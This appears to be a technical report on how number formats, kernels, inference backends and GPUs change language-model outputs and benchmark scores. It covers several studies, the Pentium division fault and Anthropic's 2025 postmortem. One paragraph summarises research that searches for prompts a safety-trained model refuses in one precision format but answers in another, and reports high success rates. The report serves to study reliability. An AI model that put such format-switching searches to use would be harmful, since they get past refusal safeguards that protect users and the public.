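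For a total near 1, even an error of 5,000 FP32 units is only 0.06%, or about 8% of one BF16 step. If the kernel then stores the total in BF16, the error usually doesn't change the stored value. About 8% of the time it moves the stored value one step closer to zero, so rounding preserves the average shift.

A dot product in a language model also involves fewer cuts than this. At length 4,096, the H100 cuts the FP32 total 256 times and, by the same estimate, loses about 128 units, or 0.2% of a BF16 step. The V100 cuts it 1,024 times and loses about 512 units. These figures leave out step 4, which also cuts the individual products and loses more when they are much smaller than the running total.

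Another reason truncation may have little effect on a benchmark score is that it shrinks results toward zero, making positive ones too small and negative ones too large. If every logit shrank by the same proportion, their order would stay the same and greedy decoding would choose the same tokens. Random sampling would become slightly more random, as it does at a higher temperature. In practice, the shrinkage varies between dot products, so it could still reverse the order of two nearly equal logits.

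Khattak and Mikaitis used their models to compare the accuracy of whole matrix multiplications. They split each high-precision number into one, two or three FP16 numbers, multiplied the parts on simulated units, and added up the products. With one FP16 number per value, all the processors had nearly the same error, presumably because the error from rounding the inputs to FP16 was much larger than any other. With two or three, the older V100 was about 100 times as accurate as the newer B200 for sums of a million terms, even though the B200 keeps more bits. The error fell when they changed the B200 model to round its FP32 result to nearest. They suspect truncation is the cause but leave a full analysis for later.

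In similar simulations by Khattak and colleagues, the three AMD designs had similar errors, while the B200's error was consistently larger and grew with the length of the sum. The calculation predicts this kind of growth for a bias. Neither experiment involved a language model, though. Ordinary inference resembles the case with one low-precision number for each value, where the processors hardly differed.

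Differences between units do not always have a consistent direction. Khattak and colleagues simulated an iterative signal-processing algorithm on several AMD units and the B200, and found differences too small to see on a plot. They caution that the errors may build up towards the reference result at some frequencies and away from it at others.

### TF32

TF32 loses accuracy before the addition begins. It has 8 exponent bits, like FP32, but only 10 stored significand bits, like FP16. With the sign bit, that makes 19 bits, so Khattak and Mikaitis call it tf19. When a program passes FP32 numbers to the matrix unit, the unit shortens each significand to 10 stored bits, multiplies the shortened numbers, and returns an FP32 result. The format of the inputs and outputs doesn't show that the unit dropped 13 bits from each input. Some software has enabled TF32 by default, to its users' surprise,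 so a run labelled FP32 may not use full precision.

Khattak and colleagues multiplied 1 + 2⁻¹⁰ + 2⁻¹¹ by 1 on CDNA 3 to test how the unit shortens its inputs. Rounding to nearest would have given 1 + 2⁻⁹, but the unit returned 1 + 2⁻¹⁰, so it truncates. For example, it shortens an input of 1.0019 to 1.00098, although 1.00195 is much closer.

If the digits of the inputs are evenly spread, truncation makes each input about 0.034% too small in magnitude on average, and each product about 0.07% too small. Adding positive and negative products does not cancel this error, because they all shrink by the same proportion on average, and so does their sum. The MI300 also rounds running sums down, which adds a further error. However, many models store their weights in BF16, which has only seven stored significand bits, so the weights pass through TF32 unchanged. In such a model, only the activations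 (the numbers computed while the model runs) would lose digits.

### When rounding to nearest is biased

Rounding to nearest is unbiased only if the exact results fall evenly on both sides of the midpoints between representable numbers. The sum of a thousand ones, which stuck at 256 in BF16, did not meet this condition. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, found a less artificial case while investigating a failure in the training of GPT-2, an early language model. They did not measure a benchmark score.

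For more than two years, users had reported that training GPT-2 in BF16 could go well for several thousand steps and then collapse, with the loss (a measure of prediction error) rising suddenly. This happened with flash attention, a fast method that computes attention in blocks to avoid storing a huge table of scores. Using standard attention or FP32 prevented the collapse but slowed training.

Qiu and Yao trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on four A100 GPUs, using BF16 in the forward pass. They recorded the batches of text from a run that had failed and fed them to every later run in the same order, so that the data could not explain any difference in outcome. Then they changed one part of the computation at a time.

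| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Process the whole text as one block | Collapse |
| Use flash attention in layer 2 only | Collapse |
| Use standard attention in layer 2 and flash attention elsewhere | Stable |
| Compute the correction term δ by an equivalent formula that avoids the BF16 output | Stable |
| Compute the attention output in FP32 | Stable |
| Compute the output in FP32 for only six of the 12 attention heads | Stable |
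| Compute only the product of attention weights and values in FP32 | Stable |

The first result cleared the block-by-block method of blame, and the others narrowed the cause down to one matrix product in one layer. (An attention head is one of several attention calculations that a layer carries out in parallel.)

In that product, the model combines information from different tokens. It calculates a score for each token, subtracts the highest score from all of them, and exponentiates the results to get the weights. The token with the highest score therefore gets a weight of exp(0), which is exactly 1. The model multiplies each token's values by its weight, adds up the products, and later divides the total by the sum of the weights.

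The error arises when two tokens tie for the highest score. Both get a weight of 1, so their BF16 values enter the sum unchanged. Suppose both values lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 numbers are 0.015625 apart. Their sum lies between −4 and −8, where the gap is twice as wide, so about half of the possible sums fall exactly midway between two BF16 numbers. On their own, these midway sums would round up about as often as down. But the unit adds the products in FP32 and rounds to BF16 only at the end, so the total also contains small contributions from other tokens. In the feature that Qiu and Yao examined, the values were mostly negative, so these contributions would tend to push the total just past the midpoint on the negative side.

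In their worked example, the exact total is −4.70399. This is slightly beyond −4.703125, the midpoint between the neighbouring BF16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875, so it rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. When the sum of the two large values is itself a BF16 number, rounding removes only the small contributions and leaves a small positive error. The large errors are therefore all negative. If the two cases are equally common, the average error is nearly a quarter of a BF16 step away from zero. Truncation would cause an average error about twice as large, towards zero.

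Training turned this bias into a collapse. After each batch, the program calculates gradients, which determine how to change the weights. Flash attention uses the correction term δ in this calculation. For each token, δ is the sum of the attention output's entries multiplied by their gradients. In the features with the largest errors, the gradients were negative as well, so the negative rounding errors made δ too large. Qiu and Yao derived the effect on the gradient of the query weights, one of the matrices used to calculate attention scores:

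FP32 gradient − BF16 gradient ≈ α × R × Σ_T (δ_BF16[T] − δ_FP32[T])

Here T runs over the tokens, α is a fixed scaling factor, and R is a matrix that had nearly the same pattern for different tokens and training steps. Over the 100 steps that Qiu and Yao tracked before the collapse, the sum of the differences in δ was consistently positive, so they accumulated instead of cancelling. Each step therefore pushed the weights in the same direction, until they grew abnormally large and training broke down.

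The fix changes the number subtracted from the scores. In exact arithmetic this leaves the final attention unchanged, because the later division cancels any constant subtracted from all the scores. If two or more tokens share the highest score and that score is positive, Qiu and Yao's version subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice its value. If the shared score is negative, it subtracts nothing. With two scores of 3, for example, it subtracts 6, and both weights become exp(−3), or about 0.05. Multiplying by such a weight fills the low digits of the product with a mixture of zeros and ones, so the rounding errors no longer tend to have the same sign. A simpler fix, subtracting a small fixed amount every time, would bring the problem back because the weights themselves would be rounded in a consistent direction.

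With the fix, GPT-2 trained in BF16 for 600,000 steps without collapsing under each of two training algorithms. A larger version was stable for 100,000 steps. This is good evidence for the explanation, as is the fact that changing a single product to FP32 had the same effect. Qiu and Yao caution that they analysed only one failure in one model. They also saw tied highest scores in Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent model, but do not claim that it would fail.

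A benchmark run does not change the weights, so the error cannot build up from one step to the next as it did in training. The same one-sided rounding could still occur in each attention calculation, but its effect on the score is unknown.

Qiu and Yao report that their findings were consistent on the A100, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. The bias came from the number format and the structure of the data, which all three processors shared. Someone who repeated the BF16 run on another of these processors would probably have seen the same collapse and might have blamed the model. Changing the number format or the attention software on the original machine exposed the error.

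## How far do scores move when hardware, precision or software changes?

In controlled experiments, changing the platform has moved benchmark scores by 0 to about 17 percentage points. The largest shifts came from software defaults that change the prompt or how tokens are chosen, rather than from rounding. Shifts from rounding had no consistent direction, and many were no larger than chance would produce given the size of the test.

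In an early experiment, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen varied the platform for training as well as testing (*Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, 2023). They modified three small example programs written with Keras, a machine-learning library, to run deterministically. They then ran each program five times on each of 13 processors (ten CPUs and three GPUs) in each of four software environments, for a total of 780 results. Accuracy varied by more than 6% across the environments for two of the programs, a film-review classifier and a credit-card fraud detector. The third, which recognised handwritten digits, always scored above 99%.

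For the film reviews, the range on GPUs exceeded 8% because of a bug. Two of the environments contained a faulty version of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, which made results vary between runs. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but a TensorFlow release from July 2022 still included it. With a newer version of cuDNN, all three programs gave deterministic results. Small differences also build up from step to step during training, so experiments with fixed weights are a better guide to benchmark scores.

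### GPU type, GPU count and number format

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two are reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B), and two answer more directly (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They ran each model with greedy decoding in BF16, FP16 and FP32, using the same 12 settings for each precision. The settings covered every combination of GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). Because batch size varied too, the results mix differences between platforms with run error.

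The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 settings, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and format | DeepSeek (Qwen 7B) | DeepSeek (Llama 8B) | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, BF16 | 9.15 | 4.60 | 1.71 | 1.92 |
| AIME'24, FP16 | 5.74 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.30 |
| AIME'24, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500, BF16 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MATH500, FP16 | 1.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
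| MATH500, FP32 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 |

FP32 removed nearly all of the variation. FP16 usually fell between FP32 and BF16, though in two cases it varied more than BF16. On AIME'24, the reasoning models varied much more than the other models.

The texts changed far more often than the scores. On MATH500, the first DeepSeek model's text differed between at least two of the 12 settings for 99.6% of the problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. The texts first differed after an average of 65 tokens in BF16, 395 in FP16 and 1,826 in FP32. The BF16 scores had a standard deviation of only about one point, because most of the different texts reached the same answer or changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right.

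On AIME'24, the length of the model's answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens in BF16. Changing GPUs could therefore make a new method appear to shorten a model's reasoning by a large amount.

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the top token varied before the generated texts diverged. For the same model on A100s, the standard deviation was 0.42 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16. Rounding would produce roughly this sixfold difference, since FP16 has steps eight times as fine. The probabilities also varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S in nearly every comparison. The scores showed no such pattern, since most changes in probability do not flip an answer.

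### How much of the spread is chance?

A standard deviation of 9.15 points looks alarming, but AIME'24 has only 30 questions. Suppose that a model had a probability *p* of answering each question correctly, with an independent draw for every question in every setting. The standard deviation of its score over N questions would be

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For p = 0.5 and N = 30, this gives √(0.25/30), or 9.13 points by this report's own calculation, which nearly equals the figure that Yuan and colleagues measured. The measured spread therefore does not by itself prove that any GPU is biased. It could arise if BF16 rounding led the model to a different chain of reasoning in each setting, without making right answers more or less likely.

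Independent draws would give an expected standard deviation of at most 9.13 points, and less when the questions differ in difficulty. If a model always solved ten of the questions, never solved another ten and had an even chance on the rest, the standard deviation would be 5.3 points. A standard deviation estimated from 12 scores is also imprecise. If the true value were 6.5 points, about one in 40 such experiments would give an estimate of 9.15 or more. The measured spread may be somewhat larger than chance alone would produce, but the evidence is weak.

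Comparing scores between the two GPU types is a more direct test for bias. Yuan and colleagues print individual scores only for the A100, but they also give standard deviations for each GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Each score must be a whole number of questions out of 30, and by this report's calculation, only one set of L40S scores fits these constraints. The table shows how many AIME'24 questions DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered correctly in BF16, including the reconstructed L40S scores.

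| GPUs | Batch size 8 | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two A100 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Four A100 | 13 | 16 | 14 |
| Two L40S (reconstructed) | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Four L40S (reconstructed) | 12 | 12 | 19 |

In FP32, the model answered 13 correctly in every setting.

The A100 averages 13.7 correct answers and the L40S 12.2, a difference of 5 percentage points with a standard error of 5.3, so the experiment can't distinguish the two GPUs. The average over all 12 BF16 settings is 12.9, almost exactly the FP32 score. On this test, BF16 made the score much less repeatable but not noticeably lower on average. However, the BF16 average has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so BF16 could still bias the score by a few points in either direction.

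Larger benchmarks allow a finer comparison. Yuan and colleagues give the A100 scores of the same model on five benchmarks, three of which are the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Averaging over the six A100 settings and subtracting the FP32 average from the BF16 average gives these differences (again the report's own arithmetic):

| Benchmark | BF16 average | FP32 average | Difference |
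|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 45.6% | 43.3% | +2.2 |
| MATH500 | 86.7% | 86.8% | −0.1 |
| LiveCodeBench-Easy | 72.7% | 73.5% | −0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench-Medium | 28.9% | 30.4% | −1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench-Hard | 6.2% | 5.3% | +0.9 |

BF16 did better on two benchmarks and worse on three. These results show no sign of a fault that damaged the model's reasoning in BF16, since such a fault should have lowered most of the scores.

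### The same test with random sampling

Yuan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with random sampling at a temperature of 0.7. This time they used only A100s, in six settings (two or four GPUs, each with three batch sizes), and averaged several runs in each setting. The standard deviations below, in percentage points, are across the six averages for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Benchmark | Runs per setting | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
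|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 16 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| AIME'24 | 64 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| MATH500 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The paper concludes that lower precision usually adds variance even when the model samples at random, and the MATH500 row supports this. On AIME'24, however, FP32 had the widest spread with 64 runs, which the paper attributes to the small number of questions.

Increasing the number of runs can separate run error from fixed differences between settings, because four times as many runs should halve the run error and leave any fixed difference unchanged. Averaged over the three formats, the standard deviation on AIME'24 fell from 1.24 to 0.55 points for this model and from 1.42 to 0.74 for the other DeepSeek model. Both fell by about half, so most of the spread was run error. Any fixed difference between most of these settings is therefore at most a fraction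 of a point, at least for GPU count and batch size.

A small spread in FP32 scores can make a model's ability seem more precisely measured than it is. With 16 runs per setting, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.46% on AIME'24 in all six FP32 settings. Independent samples would hardly ever agree so closely. The likely reason is that every setting used the same random seeds, and in FP32 the same seeds produced the same answers, or at least answers that were graded the same. If so, the six scores together give little more information about the model's ability than any one of them.

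This matters for one result that looks like a bias. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 84.8% in BF16 and 83.8% in FP32, and all six BF16 scores were above all six FP32 scores. But if the FP32 settings shared most of their random draws, their average is about as uncertain as a single four-run average. Using the earlier run variance of 0.04 per question, the standard error would be about 0.45 points, making the gap about two standard errors. The other DeepSeek model scored almost the same in both formats, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.2 points lower in BF16. The BF16 figures printed for the fourth model duplicate another model's, so they can't be used. One gap of this size among three models is weak evidence of a real difference.

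### Five backends on one GPU

Much larger differences appear when the software changes. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, David Pape, Jonathan Evertz and Lea Schönherr compared five inference backends (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama), using Hugging Face transformers as the reference. Transformers is a widely used library that is slower but closer to the way researchers define models. They ran everything on a single H100 in FP16, with greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and prepared the prompts outside the backends so that every backend received the same text.

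The experiment tested five models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: GSM8K (1,319 problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA Verified (which tests factual knowledge) and LiveCodeBench. The researchers ran every combination with 12 seeds.

On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% with transformers and 61.87% with Ollama, a spread of 16.6 points. Each of the six backends returned the same score in all 12 runs, so the standard deviation between seeds was zero. Repeating the test 12 times with Ollama alone would therefore have given no reason to doubt its score. The standard deviation was also zero for many other combinations.

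Chance accounted for the spread on AIME'24, but the 16.6-point gap here must have another cause. For a model that scores about 75%, independent draws on 1,319 questions would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest of six such scores would differ by about 3 points on average. On GPQA, the same model's six scores ranged over 8.6 points, close to the 8.5 or so expected from independent draws on 198 questions. This calculation again gives an upper limit for chance, because it ignores differences in difficulty between questions, but the GPQA spread needs no explanation beyond chance.

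The individual answers also changed mainly in one direction. Ollama disagreed with transformers on 361 GSM8K answers (27.37%), and its score was lower by the equivalent of 219 questions. At least 219 answers therefore changed from right to wrong, and at most 71 changed from wrong to right. Any remaining changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Platform-specific differences without a common direction would have produced roughly equal numbers of right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes.

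Among the other models, the spread on GSM8K was 10.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and less than half a point for the three Qwen3 models. No backend was consistently best. Transformers had the best average rank across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but it was the sole top scorer in only seven. With GSM8K excluded, vLLM ranked first on average.

Switching from transformers to another backend changed the order of the models in only one of 20 comparisons. On GPQA with transformers, Qwen3 4B answered 71 questions correctly (35.86%) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 66 (33.33%). With LMDeploy, Qwen3 4B fell to 70 (35.35%) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose to 71 (35.86%). The other models' scores were mostly too far apart for such small shifts to reorder them.

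### The same backends on another GPU

The researchers then repeated the GSM8K test for two of the models on an L40, an NVIDIA GPU with a different architecture from the H100. This is the cleanest of these hardware comparisons because the software, number format and batch size stayed the same. The changes in the table were calculated for this report by subtracting the scores.

| Backend | DeepSeek 7B, H100 | DeepSeek 7B, L40 | Change | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 | Change |
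|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 | −0.46 | 84.23 | 83.93 | −0.30 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 0 | 84.15 | 84.00 | −0.15 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | −0.23 | 84.53 | 84.76 | +0.23 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | −0.16 | 74.30 | 73.31 | −0.99 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | +0.68 | 84.23 | 83.62 | −0.61 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | +0.22 | 83.85 | 84.08 | +0.23 |

Changing the GPU moved every score by less than one point, with some scores rising and others falling. The low scores appeared on both GPUs with Ollama and, for the DeepSeek model, with LMDeploy, so the error in this case came from the software. An evaluator who replicated the Ollama result only on a second GPU would have found close agreement and might have accepted a score more than 16 points below the reference. Both GPUs came from NVIDIA, so the comparison doesn't show how the scores would change on another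 maker's processor.

Increasing the batch size from one to four also had little effect, moving the scores of the four programs tested by at most about half a point. The test could not include Ollama or llama.cpp.

### Hidden defaults and numerical drift

To find the causes, the researchers switched off one feature at a time on GSM8K and GPQA. The two features with the largest effects did not involve rounding.

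The first was an extra token at the start of the prompt. Many models expect a special token that marks the beginning of a text. Ollama added one even though the researchers had told it to use the prompt exactly as they supplied it, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Since the prompt template for these models presumably included a start token already, the model would have received two. Removing the added token changed the GSM8K scores as follows:

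- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on Ollama: up 7.35 points
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on LMDeploy: up 4.70 points
- Llama 3.1 8B on Ollama: up 8.34 points

Qwen3 4B doesn't use a start token, so this default did not affect it.

The second was a repetition penalty of 1.1, which Ollama applied by default. A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared, to discourage repetition. It usually divides positive logits by the penalty, so a logit of 22 would drop to 20. That change is 16 times as large as the 0.125 gap between "know" and "have" in the earlier near-tie. A mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers and symbols, so a penalty like this can greatly reduce accuracy. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and Llama's by 1.67.

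No run corrected both of Ollama's defaults at once. For the DeepSeek model, the separate improvements add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so either the effects overlap or correcting both would raise the score above the reference. A run with both corrections would show how much of the gap remains.

Without Ollama and LMDeploy's extra token, the remaining five programs score between 78.24% and 78.47% on the DeepSeek model. By this report's calculation, the spread shrinks from 16.6 points to 0.23, or three questions out of 1,319. For Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out Ollama reduces the spread from 10.2 points to 0.7. Nearly all of the large differences on GSM8K therefore came from programs that had not run the same test as the others.

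What remained after correcting the defaults was numerical drift, the accumulation of small rounding differences through the layers of the model. The researchers compared the backends layer by layer and found no single layer that was responsible. They tested several features that can cause such drift:

- **Prefix caching** stores the computation for the start of a prompt so that the backend can reuse it. The backend then processes the prompt in pieces, which changes the order of addition. With the DeepSeek model on GPQA, turning it off raised the score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 on llama.cpp.
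- **CUDA graphs** record a series of GPU operations and replay them as a unit. Turning them off changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points, with changes in both directions.
- **Tie-breaking** matters when two tokens have exactly the same FP16 logit. PyTorch picks the one with the lower identifying number, while LMDeploy picked whichever its parallel threads happened to settle on. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points but had little or no effect elsewhere.

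Language models generally do not depend on which thread finishes first. LMDeploy's tie-breaking is an exception, which occurs when the backend chooses the token, after the model has calculated the logits.

Prefix caching offers the best test of whether a feature shifts scores in a consistent direction, because the researchers turned it off on four backends, for three models and on two benchmarks. By this report's count, the score rose in 11 of these 24 comparisons, fell in 11 and stayed the same in two. The researchers likewise found that none of the numerical features consistently raised or lowered scores.

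A shift of 3.54 points on GPQA is a net change of only seven questions out of 198. If rounding changed the marks on 49 answers at random, the net change would have a standard deviation of seven. On the larger GSM8K benchmark, turning off prefix caching never changed a score by more than about one point.

### How small differences change the text

Three experiments from 2026 examined how a rounding error can lead to a different answer. They measured probabilities, tokens or responses to chosen prompts instead of benchmark scores, so they help explain the results above but provide no further measurements of how far scores move.

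Fu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at how much token probabilities vary between runs. The variation was substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1, and it was similar for different models. The softmax function would lead one to expect this. If the logit of a token changes by a small amount δ while the others stay fixed, its probability changes by approximately

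p(1 − p) × δ

With δ = 0.125, a probability of 50% moves by about 3 percentage points, while one of 99% moves by only 0.12. Models that are usually sure of the next token should therefore be less sensitive to the platform. Fu suggests that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate this sensitivity.

Chen (2026), in *The Integer Alibi*, changed one kernel and kept everything else fixed. The experiment used INT8 quantisation, which stores weights and activations as whole numbers between −128 and 127 and converts the results back with scale factors. Sums of whole numbers need no rounding, so the order of addition cannot change the total unless it overflows its 32-bit register. The largest product in these models was 128 × 127, or 16,256. An overflow would take more than 132,000 products of that size, and the longest sum had 12,288 products. The order of addition therefore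 cannot explain any difference between two INT8 kernels given the same inputs.

A kernel still has to multiply the exact total by two scale factors and round the result to BF16. One kernel may multiply the total by each factor in turn, while another multiplies the factors together first. On an RTX 4090, Chen compared two kernels in vLLM, one written with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library and the other in Triton, a language for GPU programs. Given identical inputs from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the kernels produced different outputs in 188 of the model's 196 layers. Only about five output values in a million differed, none by more than one BF16 step.

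Under greedy decoding, these tiny differences between the two kernels changed every answer in tests with 8 and 64 prompts on the smaller model and 16 prompts on an 8-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, each kernel still reproduced its own eight answers exactly after a restart.

Chen then rounded the weights' scale factors to powers of two, because multiplying by a power of two normally changes only the exponent and needs no rounding. All eight answers from the smaller model and all 16 from the larger one now matched, which is strong evidence that the scaling step caused the differences. Even with this change, vLLM and SGLang matched on only one answer in eight, because the two backends also differ in other operations.

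To see how often a single token changed, Chen gave both kernels the same preceding text at 16,384 positions. The kernels produced different tokens at 769 positions (4.7%). The rate was 34% in the 10% of positions where the top two logits were closest, and it fell to zero where they were more than about 9 apart. If each token had an independent 4.7% chance of changing, a 64-token answer would have only about a 5% chance of staying the same. It is therefore unsurprising that the texts disagreed completely, even though the arithmetic differed so little. Chen did not measure accuracy, so the two sets of answers may have been equally good.

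When Chen compared two kernels for FP8, a format that rounds during addition, 8% of the outputs differed for sums of 512 terms and 53% for sums of 32,768. The differences also grew larger. With INT8, the share of outputs that differed stayed at a few per million over the same range of lengths, but there were too few differences to rule out a modest increase.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for prompts that a safety-trained model refuses in one format and answers in another. Their directed search succeeded for an average of 84% of the prompts when comparing BF16 with FP16, and for 99.5% when comparing 16-bit with 8-bit integers. Undirected searches on two of the models, using BF16 and FP16, succeeded for between 0% and 8%. Such inputs exist for most of the tested prompts but are hard to find by chance, and the high success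 rates do not measure how often ordinary benchmark questions would be affected.

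## Which real faults have shown up as differences between platforms?

People discovered several faults in processors and numerical software when they ran the same calculation on a second machine. In other cases, users' complaints or a stalled training run gave the first warning, and the second machine only helped to find the cause. Most of the faults below damaged something other than a benchmark score, but they show what sort of error a comparison can catch.

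### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided some pairs of numbers wrongly. It calculated quotients in base four, one digit at a time, using the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Negative digits let the processor correct a slightly wrong choice at the next step, just as 29 can be written as 3 tens minus 1, so it could pick each digit from a table using only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor.

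Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 where they should have held 2. The later digits cannot make up for an error of that size. Even if they are all 2, they add at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + …, or 2/3 of a unit in the current position, whereas an entry that must be 2 stands for at least 5/3. The best-known example is due to Tim Coe, an engineer who worked out the Pentium's division method from its wrong answers:

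| 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.333820449136241 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.333739068902038 |

When a flawed Pentium divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, the result is wrong from the fifth significant digit on. Multiplying the result by the divisor and subtracting the product from 4,195,835 should give 0, but the flawed Pentium gave 256.

Intel blamed a script that left out five entries when it transferred the table to the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of photographs of the circuit, counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. It instead traces them all to a boundary in the table that Intel had drawn one-eighth too low. The pattern of missing entries fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying error.

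Repeating a division could not reveal the Pentium's fault, because the same two numbers always gave the same wrong quotient. Ordinary use rarely revealed it either, since only about one random division in nine billion went wrong. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found it while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). According to *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011), his program calculated each reciprocal twice as a check, once with the processor's floating-point unit and once to many more digits with integer arithmetic. On the Pentium, the two sums differed by less than he expected from rounding, because the integer code used the floating-point unit for a few steps and the fault had affected both.

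On 4 October 1994 Nicely found that the Pentium's sum over the first trillion integers differed from the sum on an older 486 by far more than rounding could explain. He narrowed the range to a single pair of primes, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443. He then found which part of the computer caused the error by changing one part at a time.

| October 1994 | Test | Answer | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
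| 17 | A second Pentium, with another maker's motherboard | Wrong | His own motherboard |
| 18 | Two other programs on the first Pentium | Wrong | The C++ compiler |
| 18 | The same Pentium with its floating-point unit switched off | Right | Causes outside that unit |
| 21 | A 486 with the same type of data bus (PCI) | Right | The bus |
| 22 | A third Pentium, on display in an office supply shop | Wrong | A defect in the first two machines |

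Nicely therefore relied on comparison with other machines both to notice the error and to trace it to the Pentium. A second Pentium alone would not have revealed the error, since all the Pentiums gave the same result. Intel had already found the fault in its own testing around May 1994 and had begun to correct the chip without telling its customers.

The effect on most people's results was negligible. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once every 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once every few days. Nicely mostly agrees with Intel. He notes that roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without anyone reporting the error, and that nobody at his workplace claimed a reward that was offered for five years to anyone who caught it in ordinary work. Intel still spent $475 million replacing the chips.

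### Anthropic's missing tokens

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made its publicly available Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One was a routing error with no numerical element. Another was a wrong setting on Google's TPU processors that sometimes gave a high probability to absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third began as a rounding problem.

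In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The models calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) moved some operations to FP32 to speed them up. Two operations could then rank different tokens first.

A simplified example shows how such a disagreement can remove the most probable token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.4712, and one operation uses this FP32 value as the threshold for keeping a token. A second operation then compares BF16 copies of the probabilities with that threshold. BF16 numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4712 rounds to 0.4707, and the token is rejected for falling below a threshold that was set to its own probability.

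Anthropic added a workaround for the mismatch. In August 2025 its engineers found the cause, rewrote the code that chooses tokens, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. Removing it exposed a second fault, which affected an operation called approximate top-k. This operation finds the most probable tokens quickly but accepts some mistakes among the least probable ones. A compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

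In repeated tests, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. An evaluator who always used the same batch size might have seen the fault regularly or never.

Anthropic learned of the problem from users' complaints, not from a comparison between platforms or its own evaluations. The complaints began in early August, before this particular fault, and by the end of the month there were enough of them for Anthropic to start an investigation. The company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks before releasing changes, but these did not detect the decline users described. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the score.

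A second platform became useful once the engineers had isolated the faulty operation in a short program. The program gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors (CPUs), which was good evidence that the fault was in the TPU version and not in the code itself. Anthropic already served Claude on three kinds of AI processor (TPUs, NVIDIA's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium), so it could have compared them earlier. But comparing their benchmark scores might not have helped if the scores were too noisy to show the decline on TPUs.

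Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the change for that model on 4 September. Complaints about Claude Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, so Anthropic withdrew the change for that model too, on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4. It fixed the fault permanently by using an exact version of top-k and running more of the steps in FP32, which made the computation slightly slower. The company published no benchmark scores from the affected period, so outsiders cannot tell how large a shift went undetected in its evaluations.

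### TF32 as a silent default

When NVIDIA introduced its Ampere GPUs in 2020, PyTorch began using TF32 on them by default to multiply FP32 matrices. This was a deliberate choice, but it behaved like a fault for some users because programs that used FP32 silently lost digits from their inputs.

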